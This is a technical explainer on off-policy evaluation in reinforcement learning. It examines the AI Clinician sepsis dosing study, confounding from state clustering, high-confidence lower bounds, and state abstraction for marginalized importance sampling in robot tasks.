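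K-means clustering, which assigns each record to the nearest of a fixed number of centers, turned these variables into 750 abstract states. Two more states represented death and discharge. Each of the two treatments had five dose levels, one for no drug and four for the quartiles of the doses doctors had given, giving 25 combinations. The reward at the end of the record was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, and the discount factor was $\gamma=0.99$.

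The researchers estimated transition probabilities by counting how often patients moved from one cluster to another after each dose combination. These are the averaged transitions $\bar P$, with the doctors as the behavior policy. They dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the system would recommend only fairly common treatments, and then computed the best policy for the remaining process. This policy gave less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had. Patients in the eRI records received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the new policy.

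### A lower bound as a condition for deployment

A randomized trial is the usual way to compare treatments, but a trial of a bad dosing policy harms the patients in it. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, argues that nobody should deploy a policy learned from hospital records without certifying, at a stated level of confidence, that it improves on current practice. High-confidence off-policy evaluation, which Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced in 2015, serves this purpose. It computes from the log a number $L$ such that

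$$\Pr\big(J(\pi)\ge L\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

where the user chooses the acceptable risk $\delta$, for instance 0.05. A hospital can then refuse to go further unless $L$ exceeds the value of its present treatment. With little data $L$ is low and even a good policy has to wait, but a policy worse than the present one passes with probability at most $\delta$.

The bound starts from SIS. Rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and let $X_i$ be the return of trajectory $i$ times its importance weight. The $X_i$ average to $J(\pi)$, but a few of them can be enormous, which ruins any bound that depends on their range. The remedy is to cap each one at some $c$. Since the $X_i$ are never negative, capping can only lower their expectation, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on $J(\pi)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

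$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\min(X_i,c)\;-\;\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V_c\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}\;-\;\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

where $\hat V_c$ is the sample variance of the capped values. The evaluator has to fix $c$ without looking at these $n$ trajectories. A low cap throws away part of the value, and a high one enlarges the last term.

This guarantee applies to one policy, chosen beforehand. Developers usually score many policies and keep the best, which tends to select overestimates. Suppose 500 policies are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The highest estimate will exceed the true value by about three standard errors on average. At $\delta=0.05$, about 25 of the 500 lower bounds will be too high, and the policy with the highest bound will almost certainly be one of those. To avoid this, the evaluator can recompute the bound on data that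 wasn't used to choose the policy, or divide $\delta$ by the number of candidates.

Komorowski and colleagues built 500 models, each with its own clustering, and kept the one whose policy had the highest 95% lower bound on held-out Boston patients. After only a few models, the highest lower bound exceeded the upper bound for the doctors. This is weak evidence because the highest of many bounds rises with the number of models tried, even if the policies are all alike. The eRI test is less affected by this problem because its patients had no influence on the selection. In that test, the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI policy (quartiles 84.3 and 87.7) and 56.9 for the doctors (quartiles 54.7 and 58.8).

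The paper concluded that the value of the system's treatments was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians". It also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones, and called for prospective trials. In the university's less careful announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Wighton wrote that the technology "was found to predict the best treatment strategy for patients".

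### How many patients the estimate rests on

The estimates came from weighted importance sampling (WIS), a variant of SIS that divides by the sum of the weights. In its simplest form,

$$\hat J_{\mathrm{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i W_i\,G_i}{\sum_i W_i},\qquad W_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x_t)}{b(a_t\mid x_t)}$$

where $G_i$ is the return of patient $i$ and $x_t$ the patient's cluster at step $t$. The result always lies between the smallest and the largest return in the data. The price is a bias, which vanishes as the log grows, as Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, explain. With a single patient, for example, the weight cancels and the estimate is that patient's return, whatever the target policy.

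The shared denominator also makes the terms depend on each other, so the bound in the previous section does not carry over. In *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits*, Spear, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) give this dependence as a likely reason that WIS has so few guarantees, even for single-step decisions. The AI Clinician's developers instead computed confidence limits by bootstrapping, which recomputes the estimate on many random redraws of the same patients. They defended this as accurate with less data than exact bounds need. But a bootstrap can only redraw patients who are in the log. If the few with large weights all survived, nearly every redraw will give a high survival estimate and the interval will be narrow.

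If a policy always picks the same dose for a given patient state, any patient whose doctor deviated from it even once gets zero weight. The researchers therefore softened their policy to take the recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. This gives every patient a positive weight, though often a negligible one. If the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, a single deviation makes the weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement on an equally common dose would.

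The published figures suggest that the estimate depended on very few patients. A patient who leaves alive after eighteen steps, the full 72 hours, has a discounted return of $100\times0.99^{17}=84.3$. An estimate of 84.5 thus implies that hardly anyone with a record of that length would die, although 16.4% of the cohort died in hospital. The lower quartile, 84.3, is exactly the return of an eighteen-step survivor. When the researchers repeated the estimate with slow laboratory results delayed by four hours, the median and lower quartile were both 85.1 and the upper quartile was 86.0, the returns of survivors with seventeen and sixteen steps. Averages over hundreds of patients would seldom equal these returns, but one or two heavily weighted survivors in each redraw would easily produce them. The quartiles alone cannot prove that this happened.

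A policy very similar to the AI Clinician's shows the curse of horizon in practice. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), a group that included three of the AI Clinician's developers, trained it on MIMIC-III for *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, also with 750 clusters and 25 dose combinations. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a nonzero weight, and their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 in the whole dataset. Even for the policy closest to the doctors' own, which always gives the most common treatment in each cluster, only 167 patients had a nonzero weight.

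Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that, in the original paper's figures, a policy of never giving drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. They argued that importance sampling ignores difficult cases, where the system and the doctors tend to differ, and rewards inaction on stable patients. They also built their own version of the system from data on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, and showed it withholding drugs from one patient through hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

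The developers replied a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They objected, fairly, that the reconstruction used a different model and a small, unusual cohort, and that one patient proves nothing. They also argued that WIS had scored the no-drug policy only on untreated patients, who were the healthiest, and that the AI policy could not have benefited in the same way because it recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave. This second argument is weaker, because a policy that recommends plenty of drugs can still get its score from unusually easy cases if those are the ones in which doctors happened to agree with it throughout. The short stays in Gottesman and colleagues' count suggest that this can happen.

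In the same reply, the developers pointed out that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 clusters. This shows some coverage of single decisions. But each time a doctor takes a recommended action that has a 5% probability in the logged data, the patient's weight grows by a factor of about 20. Three such matches in a row multiply it by nearly 8,000, which is how a few patients come to dominate the estimate.

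The evidence from matching doses also has problems. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between given and recommended doses and found the same U-shaped curve for their learned policy, for a random policy and for one that never treats. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear right. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that their version of the plot averaged the gap over each patient's stay, so a patient who got a liter too much and later a liter too little counted as a perfect match.

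### Differences that doctors saw and the clusters did not

Data from more patients would fix the shortage of effective samples, but not confounding. If a doctor withholds fluid because of a bedside impression that nobody records, no statistical test on the records can detect its influence. Gottesman and colleagues therefore recommend asking clinicians whether the records contain everything that guides their decisions.

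Clustering can create the same bias even when the records are complete. Jeter and colleagues complained that the 750 states cannot represent trends. Suppose, for example, a cluster contains equal numbers of patients with falling and recovering blood pressure, and the two groups have similar average pressure over the last four hours. Doctors see the trend on the monitor and give vasopressors to 80% of the patients with falling pressure and 20% of those whose pressure is recovering. Of the patients with falling pressure, 70% survive with the drug and 50% without it. Of the recovering patients, 90% survive either way.

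Suppose there are 100 patients whose blood pressure is falling and 100 who are recovering. Doctors treat 80 of the patients with falling pressure and 20 of those recovering. Of the 100 treated patients, $56+18=74$ survive. The 100 untreated patients include 20 with falling pressure and 80 who are recovering, and $10+72=82$ of them survive. The grouped log contains only these totals.

| Policy for this cluster | True survival | Estimate from the grouped log |
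|---|---|---|
| Vasopressors for everyone | 80% | 74% |
| The doctors' own practice | 78% | 78% |
| No vasopressors | 70% | 82% |

The estimates reverse the true order, and giving no drug appears to be the best policy. The structure is the same as in example A, where the old policy distinguished between two kinds of patient and the new one did not. Here too, reward-irrelevance holds because the reward comes only at death or discharge, but transition-irrelevance fails. WIS with action probabilities taken from the clusters gives the same wrong estimates.

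This also suggests another interpretation of the no-drug result. Untreated patients were in good health, and correct weights would have compensated for this by giving a large weight to the rare severe case that went without drugs. The weights cannot compensate if the log has no such cases, or if each cluster mixes severe and mild cases and doctors left only the mild ones untreated.

Komorowski and colleagues had checked their transition model in a way that cannot detect this fault. They simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy and obtained a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data, and a mean record length of 14.51 steps, against 14.42. In the vasopressor example, the same kind of simulation would reproduce the doctors' 78% exactly, because the model's averages come from the doctors' mixture of patients, but it would still be wrong about both alternatives.

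It is unknown how much such mixing affected the AI Clinician's clusters, but results of this kind depend heavily on the clustering. When Gottesman and colleagues reran k-means with 100 clusters from different random starting points, the resulting policies recommended the same treatment as the original policy only 26% of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. The AI Clinician's developers tested the effect on evaluation more directly by holding the AI policy fixed and estimating the doctors' action probabilities from 500 different clusterings. The AI policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in 66.4% of the clusterings, and the central claim did not hold in the rest.

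They added that their selection procedure would have discarded the clusterings with low estimates anyway. This is not reassuring, because a low estimate does not show that the clustering is wrong. Random error accounts for some of the spread between clusterings, so the 66.4% does not reflect confounding alone.

A difference between patients that clustering hides is still in the original data, unlike a clinician's unrecorded bedside impression. An evaluator can check whether the difference predicts both which patients in a cluster received a drug and which state they moved to next, and split the cluster if it does.

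### A bound that tightens around the wrong value

A lower confidence bound accounts for the chance that the log contains a lucky sample of patients. Write $J_\phi(\pi)$ for the value that the estimator approaches with unlimited grouped data. The bound then guarantees only that

$$\Pr\big(J_\phi(\pi)\ge L\big)\ge1-\delta,\qquad J_\phi(\pi)=J(\pi)+B_\phi$$

where $B_\phi$ is the bias from grouping. If $B_\phi$ is positive, $L$ will exceed the true value once the log is large enough.

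In the vasopressor example, the policy of never giving the drug has a true survival rate of 70%, but its estimate tends to 82%. Suppose the hospital will adopt the policy if a 95% lower bound exceeds the doctors' 78%. With 200 logged patients, half of them untreated, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points and the bound is about 75.7%. The hospital rejects the policy, but only because the data are too noisy to support any conclusion. The bound rises to 80.0% with 2,000 patients and 81.4% with 20,000. In both cases the hospital accepts the policy, which results in eight additional deaths per hundred patients.

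A safe rule would have to subtract a margin for $B_\phi$ before comparing. As in example A, the grouped log does not contain the information needed to set this margin, so the margin has to come from the original records or from medical knowledge. Testing in other hospitals, as with eRI, does not provide it either, because doctors there read the same monitors and the test assigned their patients to the same clusters.

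### Offline evaluation of treatment policies in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now check for these faults more carefully, and some favorable estimates have failed the checks. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used data on 44,894 patients from a Korean registry to evaluate policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke. Importance sampling had an effective sample size of 0.21% of the patients, or about 94, so Rhee relied on FQE. The reward was based on disability after three months, with a penalty for early deterioration. The learned policy appeared to outperform the doctors by 0.0101 reward units ($p=0.0002$), and a standard sensitivity analysis suggested that only a very strong unrecorded confounder could account for this difference.

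Rhee then subtracted from each outcome the part predicted by the patient's condition on admission, and the advantage fell to 0.0025 ($p=0.291$). In an exact evaluation, subtracting a quantity fixed at admission would shift both policies' values equally and leave their difference unchanged. The drop therefore suggests that the earlier FQE estimate included some of the effect of patients' initial severity as an effect of treatment. The revised reward also left out separate terms for death and for good recovery, which may explain part of the drop.

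*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer system that predicts a patient's risk from similar earlier patients. On 6,928 held-out patients, the WIS estimate for its policy was 2.97 points above the doctors', with a 95% interval from 1.22 to 4.61, so it would have met a condition based on the lower bound. But among patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems, the estimate was 2.98 points below the doctors'. The interval for that subgroup included zero, though the decline relative to other patients was statistically significant. A policy can therefore pass the test on its average over all patients and still do worse in the cases where doctors most want help.

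There is little prospective evidence. A 2026 review, *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation. Imperial College London registered *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), a study of the system running in real time in intensive care, with a planned enrollment of 64. The registry entry has not been updated since February 2023 and lists the study's status as unknown. According to MedPath, a site that republishes trial registrations, clinicians at two London hospital trusts are asked whether a suggested dose seems appropriate and whether they would change their prescription. Their answers would measure agreement with the system rather than patient survival.

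Sivaraman and colleagues then ran a randomized experiment in which 228 critical care physicians chose treatments for written cases. A panel of experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of decisions. Always following the system's recommendation would have given 31.8%, yet physicians who saw that recommendation reached 56.3%, because they often changed a poor recommendation to a similar but better treatment. Their advantage over unaided physicians was not statistically significant ($p=0.077$). The gap between 31.8% and 56.3% matters for offline studies because they evaluate a policy of following every recommendation exactly, whereas a hospital that installed the system would get the decisions of doctors who have read the recommendations.

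## A robot in a maze: marginalized importance sampling on two coordinates

In the sepsis study, a few patients dominated the estimate because their weights were products over many steps. MIS avoids these products, but its ratios can become just as extreme when a state consists of many measurements. Pavse and Hanna illustrate the problem with AntUMaze, a simulated task in which an ant-like robot has to walk from one end of a U-shaped maze to the other. The robot's state has 29 dimensions, including its position, limb angles and torso orientation. The reward is 1 when the robot is within a certain distance of a fixed goal and 0 otherwise, so it depends only on the robot's two position coordinates.

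Every policy that reaches the goal must take the robot around the same bend, so successful policies follow similar paths. Their gaits can differ, because the reward does not depend on how the legs move. The robot may take long strides under one policy and shuffle under another. At the same point in the maze, its limb angles and torso orientation will almost never match under the two policies, so a log of one policy contains hardly any of the exact states that the other would visit.

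The visit-frequency ratio compares exact states, so it reflects all these differences in posture. Suppose that each of the 27 dimensions other than position multiplies the ratio by an independent factor with mean 1 and variance 0.2. The variance of the product is then $1.2^{27}-1$, or about 136, even if both policies follow the same path. Real limb angles are not independent, but modest differences in many dimensions can still multiply into extreme ratios, as modest differences at many steps do in SIS.

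Pavse and Hanna's remedy is to group all states with the same position. The grouped ratio compares how often each policy visits a position, whatever the robot's posture. Because $\phi$ simplifies only the state, the ratio still depends on the action, which for this robot consists of eight numbers.

### Two paths with the same rewards

The effect is easiest to see in TwoPath, a small decision process that Pavse and Hanna built to show it. An episode can pass through state $s_1$ or state $s_2$, and each action earns the same reward in both. The behavior policy nearly always goes through $s_1$ and the target policy nearly always through $s_2$. For one of the actions, the ratio is close to 0 in $s_1$ and close to 100 in $s_2$. When the two states are grouped, both policies visit the group equally often and the ratio is 1.

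Ratios of this size arise, for example, if 100 out of every 101 logged episodes pass through $s_1$, the target policy reverses the proportions, and both policies always take the same action there. The ratios are then 0.01 and 100, and their variance is about 98. If the reward is a fixed amount and the log has 50 episodes, there is a 61% chance that none passes through $s_2$, which makes the estimate for this step 1% of the true value. There is a 30% chance that exactly one does, which makes the estimate about twice the true value. On the grouped states, every episode has weight 1 and the estimate is exact.

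### Why grouping cannot raise the variance of the ratios

Pavse and Hanna's theorem that grouping never increases the variance of the ratios holds for any grouping. It follows because each grouped ratio is an average of the original ones over the log:

$$w_\phi(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_b\big[w^\pi(S,A)\mid\phi(S)=x,\,A=a\big]$$

The law of total variance splits the variance of any quantity into the variance of its group averages and the average variance within groups. Here it gives

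$$\operatorname{Var}_b(w^\pi)=\operatorname{Var}_b(w_\phi)+\mathbb{E}_b\big[\operatorname{Var}_b(w^\pi\mid\phi(S),A)\big]$$

Grouping removes the last term, which cannot be negative. The term is zero only if the original ratios were already equal within each group, and this condition is $w$-irrelevance. In TwoPath, the entire variance of 98 lies within the group.

If the evaluator knows the true grouped ratios and grouped states have the same rewards, the estimator is unbiased at any sample size, because every term in the average has the right expectation. Its mean squared error then equals its variance, which shrinks to zero as independent trajectories accumulate, so the estimator is also consistent.

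The coverage requirement is also weaker. Pavse and Hanna assume that the log contains every original state-action pair that the target policy would visit. But if the grouped ratios are known and the states in each group have equal rewards, the log only needs to contain each action in each group, because a posture that never occurred in the log has the same reward as those that did.

If the logged transitions are independent of each other, the estimator's variance is also no greater than with the original ratios. This result requires a slightly stronger assumption than reward-irrelevance, that grouped states have the same reward distribution and not only the same mean reward. Suppose that $s_1$ gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, while $s_2$ always gives 1. The log visits both equally often, but the target policy visits only $s_2$. With the original ratios, 0 and 2,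 the weighted reward has variance 1. The grouped ratio is 1 for both states, so the estimate includes the noisy rewards from $s_1$ and the variance rises to 4.5. When the distributions are equal, the reward gives no further information about which state in the group produced it, and the argument from total variance also applies to the weighted rewards.

Consecutive steps of a walking robot are far from independent. Write $Y_t$ for the weighted reward at step $t$ with the original ratio, and $Y_t^\phi$ for the same reward with the grouped ratio. The variance of a trajectory's total is

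$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_tY_t\Big)=\sum_t\operatorname{Var}(Y_t)+2\sum_{t<k}\operatorname{Cov}(Y_t,Y_k)$$

Grouping does not increase the individual variances, but it can increase the covariances. If a low ratio at one step tends to come with a high ratio later in the same trajectory, the two errors partly offset each other, and averaging within groups can remove this offset. Pavse and Hanna therefore add the condition that $\operatorname{Cov}(Y_t^\phi,Y_k^\phi)\le\operatorname{Cov}(Y_t,Y_k)$ for every pair of steps. This condition is sufficient, but not necessary, to keep the total variance from rising. An evaluator cannot check it on a real log because it involves the true ratios.

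### Learning the ratios: the mixture of postures

In practice the evaluator has to learn the grouped ratios from the log, where transitions are averages over the old policy's mixture of original states. Pavse and Hanna identify the mixture that would give the right answer. It is the target policy's own. With a separate share for each action, as example A required, the correct grouped transitions are

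$$\bar P_\pi(x'\mid x,a)=\sum_{s:\phi(s)=x}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\sum_{\tilde s:\phi(\tilde s)=x}d^\pi(\tilde s,a)}\;\sum_{s':\phi(s')=x'}P(s'\mid s,a)$$

Summing the balance of starts and arrivals over the states in a group gives the corresponding balance for the group, with exactly these transitions. The grouped process therefore reproduces the target policy's visit frequencies and, if rewards are equal within groups, the policy's value.

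The evaluator cannot compute these shares because they depend on $d^\pi$, the unknown numerator of the ratios. The resulting shift in transition dynamics adds to the usual difference between the two policies. Importance sampling can correct for differences in action probabilities because those are available. No comparable correction exists for the mixture once the original states are gone, although *Abstract Reward Processes* later avoided the shift by reweighting the log with original-state ratios before grouping the states.

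A simplified maze illustrates how much damage this can do. Suppose a robot walks along a corridor of 20 cells and at each step is either upright or fallen. If upright, it advances one cell with probability 0.8, and if fallen, it stays where it is. It also chooses between a careful and a hurried movement, which affects only its next posture. It is upright at the next step with probability 0.9 after a careful movement and 0.1 after a hurried one. The behavior policy chooses each movement with probability 0.5, while the target policy always chooses the careful one.

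Now let $\phi$ keep the cell and drop the posture. The reward depends only on the cell and neither policy takes posture into account, so reward-irrelevance and $\pi$-irrelevance both hold. In the log, the robot is upright half of the time, and both movements appear to advance it with probability $0.5\times0.8=0.4$. Under the target policy it would be upright 90% of the time and advance with probability 0.72. Leaving aside the posture at the start, a reward of 1 on arrival has the expected discounted value

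$$\left(\frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma(1-p)}\right)^{20}$$

where $p$ is the probability of advancing. With $\gamma=0.99$, the target policy's value is 0.76. Ratios learned from the grouped log give 0.61, which is also the behavior policy's value, so the evaluator would conclude that careful movement makes no difference.

Choosing the logged actions by coin flip avoided the error in example A but does not help here, because the mix of upright and fallen robots now depends on the *previous* action. The target policy's past actions follow a different distribution from the logged ones, even when the current choice is random. Transition-irrelevance would remove the problem, because upright and fallen robots would then advance with the same probability.

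### Learning the ratios: the missing policy

The balance condition that determines the ratios also contains the target policy's action probabilities in the next state. For a group of states, this probability is an average of $\pi(a\mid s)$ over the members, again weighted by how often the target policy would visit each one. The evaluator therefore does not know the target policy on the grouped states, even though its probabilities on the original states are available.

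With $\pi$-irrelevance, the shares don't matter, so the algorithm can draw an action from $\pi$ in the original next state recorded in the log and treat it as the policy's action for the whole group. AntUMaze violates this condition badly. A policy that chose joint commands from the two coordinates alone would give the same commands to a robot in mid-stride and to one on its back at the same position, so the robot could hardly walk.

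Transition-irrelevance and $\pi$-irrelevance are sufficient conditions, and a short calculation identifies the error that they prevent. Take any function $f$ of a group and an action. Let $g_f(s,a)$ be the expected value of $f(\phi(S'),A')$ after the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, with $A'$ drawn from $\pi$ in the original next state. The true grouped ratios then satisfy the balance condition on the grouped log up to the error

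$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_b\Big[\operatorname{Cov}_b\big(w^\pi(S,A),\,g_f(S,A)\mid\phi(S),A\big)\Big]$$

The two conditions together make $g_f$ the same for all states in a group, so this covariance is zero. It is also zero if the original ratios are equal within the group. More generally, it is small when the postures that are more common under the target policy than in the log lead, on average, to similar places and actions as the other postures at that position. In the corridor it is large, because upright robots are more common under the target policy and more likely to advance. For the ant, its size depends on the two gaits being compared.

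### The AbstractBestDICE objective

Pavse and Hanna estimate the grouped ratios with an adaptation of BestDICE, an algorithm from the DICE family of MIS methods that Yang, Nachum and colleagues published in 2020. In preliminary experiments, it had performed much better than alternatives such as DualDICE. The adapted version, AbstractBestDICE, replaces each state by its group. With $X=\phi(S)$, $X'=\phi(S')$ and $X_1=\phi(S_1)$, it solves

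$$\begin{aligned}\min_{\nu,\lambda}\;\max_{\zeta\ge0}\quad&-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_b\big[\zeta(X,A)^2\big]\\&+\mathbb{E}_b\big[\zeta(X,A)\big(\gamma\,\nu(X',A')-\nu(X,A)-\lambda\big)\big]\\&+(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(X_1,A_1)\big]+\lambda\end{aligned}$$

where $A'$ and $A_1$ are actions drawn from the target policy. The function $\zeta$ is the candidate for the grouped ratio. The function $\nu$ plays the part of $f$ in the balance condition, and $\lambda$ is a single number.

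The terms that contain $\nu$ add up to the amount by which $\zeta$ violates the balance condition for the function $\nu$. If there is any violation, scaling $\nu$ up can push the objective toward minus infinity. The terms with $\lambda$ add up to $\lambda(1-\mathbb{E}_b[\zeta])$, which forces the ratios to average 1 in the same way. Because the objective is concave in $\zeta$ and linear in $\nu$ and $\lambda$, the order of minimization and maximization does not affect the solution. The true ratio is the only $\zeta$ that satisfies the balance condition for every $\nu$ and averages 1, provided that the grouped log has the right transitions and the right policy.

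The squared term does not change this solution, but it gives the inner maximization a unique, finite maximizer. For fixed $\nu$ and $\lambda$, the best $\zeta(x,a)$ is the average of $\gamma\nu(X',A')-\nu(x,a)-\lambda$ over the logged transitions from group $x$ with action $a$, or zero if that average is negative.

For the robots, Pavse and Hanna represent $\zeta$ and $\nu$ with trained function approximators rather than tables, using a separate learning rate for each. They compute the final estimate by weighting the logged rewards by $\zeta$.

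The objective contains no check of transition-irrelevance or $\pi$-irrelevance. In the corridor, AbstractBestDICE could reach its optimum perfectly and still return 0.61.

### Experiments on TwoPath and four robots

In TwoPath, all three conditions hold and the true ratios are available, so the variance theorem can be tested without learning them. Across 15 trials and several log sizes, the estimator had a substantially lower mean squared error with the true grouped ratios than with the true original ratios. Pavse and Hanna then gave AbstractBestDICE 300 trajectories, and the visit frequencies implied by its ratios closely matched those from 300 trajectories of the target policy.

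They also ran versions of TwoPath that violate the conditions, and the learned ratios could be less accurate there. The variance theorem holds for any grouping, so it still applies in these cases, but it covers only the true ratios, not the learned ones.

The other four tasks are simulated robots. Pavse and Hanna chose each grouping by hand, from their knowledge of the reward function.

| Task | State dimensions, before and after | What the grouping keeps | Reward depends on |
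|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, an arm moving to a goal | 11 → 4 | Vector from arm to goal, angular velocities | Distance from arm to goal |
| Walker2D, a two-legged walker | 18 → 3 | Horizontal and vertical position, angle of the top of the body | Distance from the start |
| Pusher, an arm pushing an object to a goal | 23 → 6 | Vectors from object to arm and from object to goal | The two corresponding distances |
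| AntUMaze | 29 → 2 | Position | Whether the robot is near the goal |

In all four, the grouping satisfies only the reward condition. Reacher's grouping, for instance, drops the joint angles, but a bent arm and a straight one with the same angular velocities move the tip in different directions. For Walker2D, Pavse and Hanna used the distance from the start as the reward, and the three remaining dimensions determine that distance.

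They measured accuracy by relative mean squared error. For each log, they divided the squared error of the estimate by the squared difference between the target policy's true value and the average reward in the log. An estimate equal to the log's average reward would therefore score 1.

AbstractBestDICE had a lower relative error than BestDICE run on the original states in all four tasks, with logs of up to 1,000 trajectories and 15 trials for each setting. Pavse and Hanna trained both algorithms for 100,000 epochs under various hyperparameters, then compared them using the hyperparameters that gave each algorithm its lowest final error. Choosing them this way requires knowing the true value. Pavse and Hanna intended to compare the algorithms under favorable conditions, so a user who has only a log should expect higher errors than those reported.

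For that user, sensitivity to hyperparameters matters more. Pavse and Hanna varied the two learning rates together, up to 0.001, on AntUMaze with logs of only five trajectories. AbstractBestDICE's error fluctuated less than BestDICE's. This helps in practice because an evaluator cannot tell from the log which learning rate produced a good estimate.

### How good results can coexist with failed conditions

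Hao and colleagues warn of a large bias when a grouping doesn't preserve the Markov property. AntUMaze's grouping almost certainly doesn't, since it discards velocity, and the robot's previous position would help predict its next one. Yet the grouped estimates were better than the ungrouped ones. The two findings are compatible because mean squared error is the sum of variance and squared bias. With a small log, grouping can reduce variance enough to outweigh a considerable bias.

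In an invented example, an estimator on the original states has no bias and a relative error of $40/n$ with $n$ trajectories, while the grouped estimator has a relative error of $4/n+0.01$. The 0.01 comes from a permanent bias of a tenth of the gap between the target policy's value and the log's average reward. The errors are 0.4 and 0.05 at 100 trajectories, and 0.04 and 0.014 at 1,000. The ungrouped estimator becomes more accurate after 3,600 trajectories, and at 10,000 its error is less than half of the grouped one's. Experiments that end at 1,000 trajectories could not distinguish this case from one in which grouping causes no bias.

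The source of the improvement is also uncertain. One explanation, which TwoPath directly supports, is that the true ratios have lower variance. But a function of two coordinates is easier to learn than a function of 29, so some of the gain on the robots may come from easier training. Separating the two effects would require the true ratios for the robots. BestDICE, the method used for comparison, is not unbiased in practice, because it has to learn its own ratios from the same small logs and can get them wrong.

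The results are good evidence that grouping by reward-relevant features can make MIS more accurate on logs of this size, but they do not establish that reward-irrelevance alone is enough. Pavse and Hanna describe the other two conditions as strict and hard to verify, and acknowledge that consistency may not be guaranteed without them. Hao and colleagues later extended the analysis to other estimators. In *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Pavse and Hanna moved to learning a representation for FQE instead of choosing one by hand.

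## Encoders trained to meet the conditions

Pavse and Hanna could reduce AntUMaze to two coordinates because they knew how the simulator computes the reward. In a hospital record or a game console's memory, nobody knows in advance which measurements matter. Hao and colleagues therefore train a neural network, the encoder, to learn a grouping of states from the log. The encoder turns each state into a short list of numbers, its code, and states with the same code form a group. Training minimizes a sum of losses, most of which measure how badly the codes violate a particular condition.

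The method alternates between a forward step, based on model-irrelevance, and a backward step, based on backward-model-irrelevance. Each step compresses the previous step's codes. Hao and colleagues call the result a deep state abstraction.

### The forward step

Reward-irrelevance holds if the code and the action are enough to predict the expected reward. Transition-irrelevance holds if they are enough to predict the next code. The forward step trains a reward network $\hat r$ and a transition network $\hat T$ together with the encoder $\phi$, using the losses

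$$\mathcal L_r=\mathbb{E}_b\big[(R-\hat r(\phi(S),A))^2\big],\qquad \mathcal L_T=\mathbb{E}_b\big[\lVert\hat T(\phi(S),A)-\phi(S')\rVert^2\big]$$

An encoder that gives every state the same code brings the transition loss to zero. Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that training an encoder with a transition model alone easily leads to this collapse. Hao and colleagues add two penalties to discourage it. The first averages $e^{-\text{distance}}$ over random pairs of codes, so it is largest when all codes coincide. The second penalizes the squared difference between a fixed number and the distance between the codes of consecutive states. They describe the second penalty as a limit on how far a code may jump in one step, but it also penalizes consecutive codes that are closer together than the fixed number.

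The penalties also discourage legitimate mergers. If all rewards were equal, merging all states would satisfy model-irrelevance, but the penalties would still push the states' codes apart.

The remaining loss is the squared error of an FQE regression on the codes. It compensates for a weakness of the transition loss, which compares only average next codes. For example, one state may always lead to code 0, while another leads to −1 or 1 with equal probability. Both average next codes are 0, so merging the two states does not increase the transition loss, even though the merger violates transition-irrelevance. The merger does increase the FQE loss if codes −1 and 1 have a high value and code 0 has a low one.

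Valid estimates also require $\pi$-irrelevance. Hao and colleagues obtain it by appending the target policy's action probabilities to the code, so that two states can share a combined code only if the target policy assigns them the same action probabilities. They state that the combined code also satisfies $Q$-irrelevance. But their proof assumes a single grouping that meets both model-irrelevance and $\pi$-irrelevance, and appending the probabilities afterwards can break model-irrelevance.

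For example, suppose action 1 always earns a reward of 1 and action 0 earns nothing, so that $\phi$ may merge all states. The target policy takes action 1 only when a light is on, and a timer in the state determines whether the light will be on at the next step. The joined code records the light but not the timer. Two states with the light off but different timer settings then share a code and have different Q-values. The FQE loss gives some protection against this merging, because the loss falls if the encoder keeps the timer.

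### The backward step

Backward-model-irrelevance concerns how the process arrived at a state. Grouped states must have the same action probabilities under the behavior policy and the same probability for each combination of previous action and previous abstract state. If they also have the same action probabilities under the target policy, they have the same visit-frequency ratio, and all four estimators are valid on the grouped states.

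The backward step replaces the reward and transition losses with three others:

- The behavior loss measures how well a network predicts the logged action from the code.
- The inverse-model loss measures how well a network predicts the action from the codes before and after it.
- The density-ratio loss measures how well a classifier tells the codes of truly consecutive states from those of mismatched pairs.

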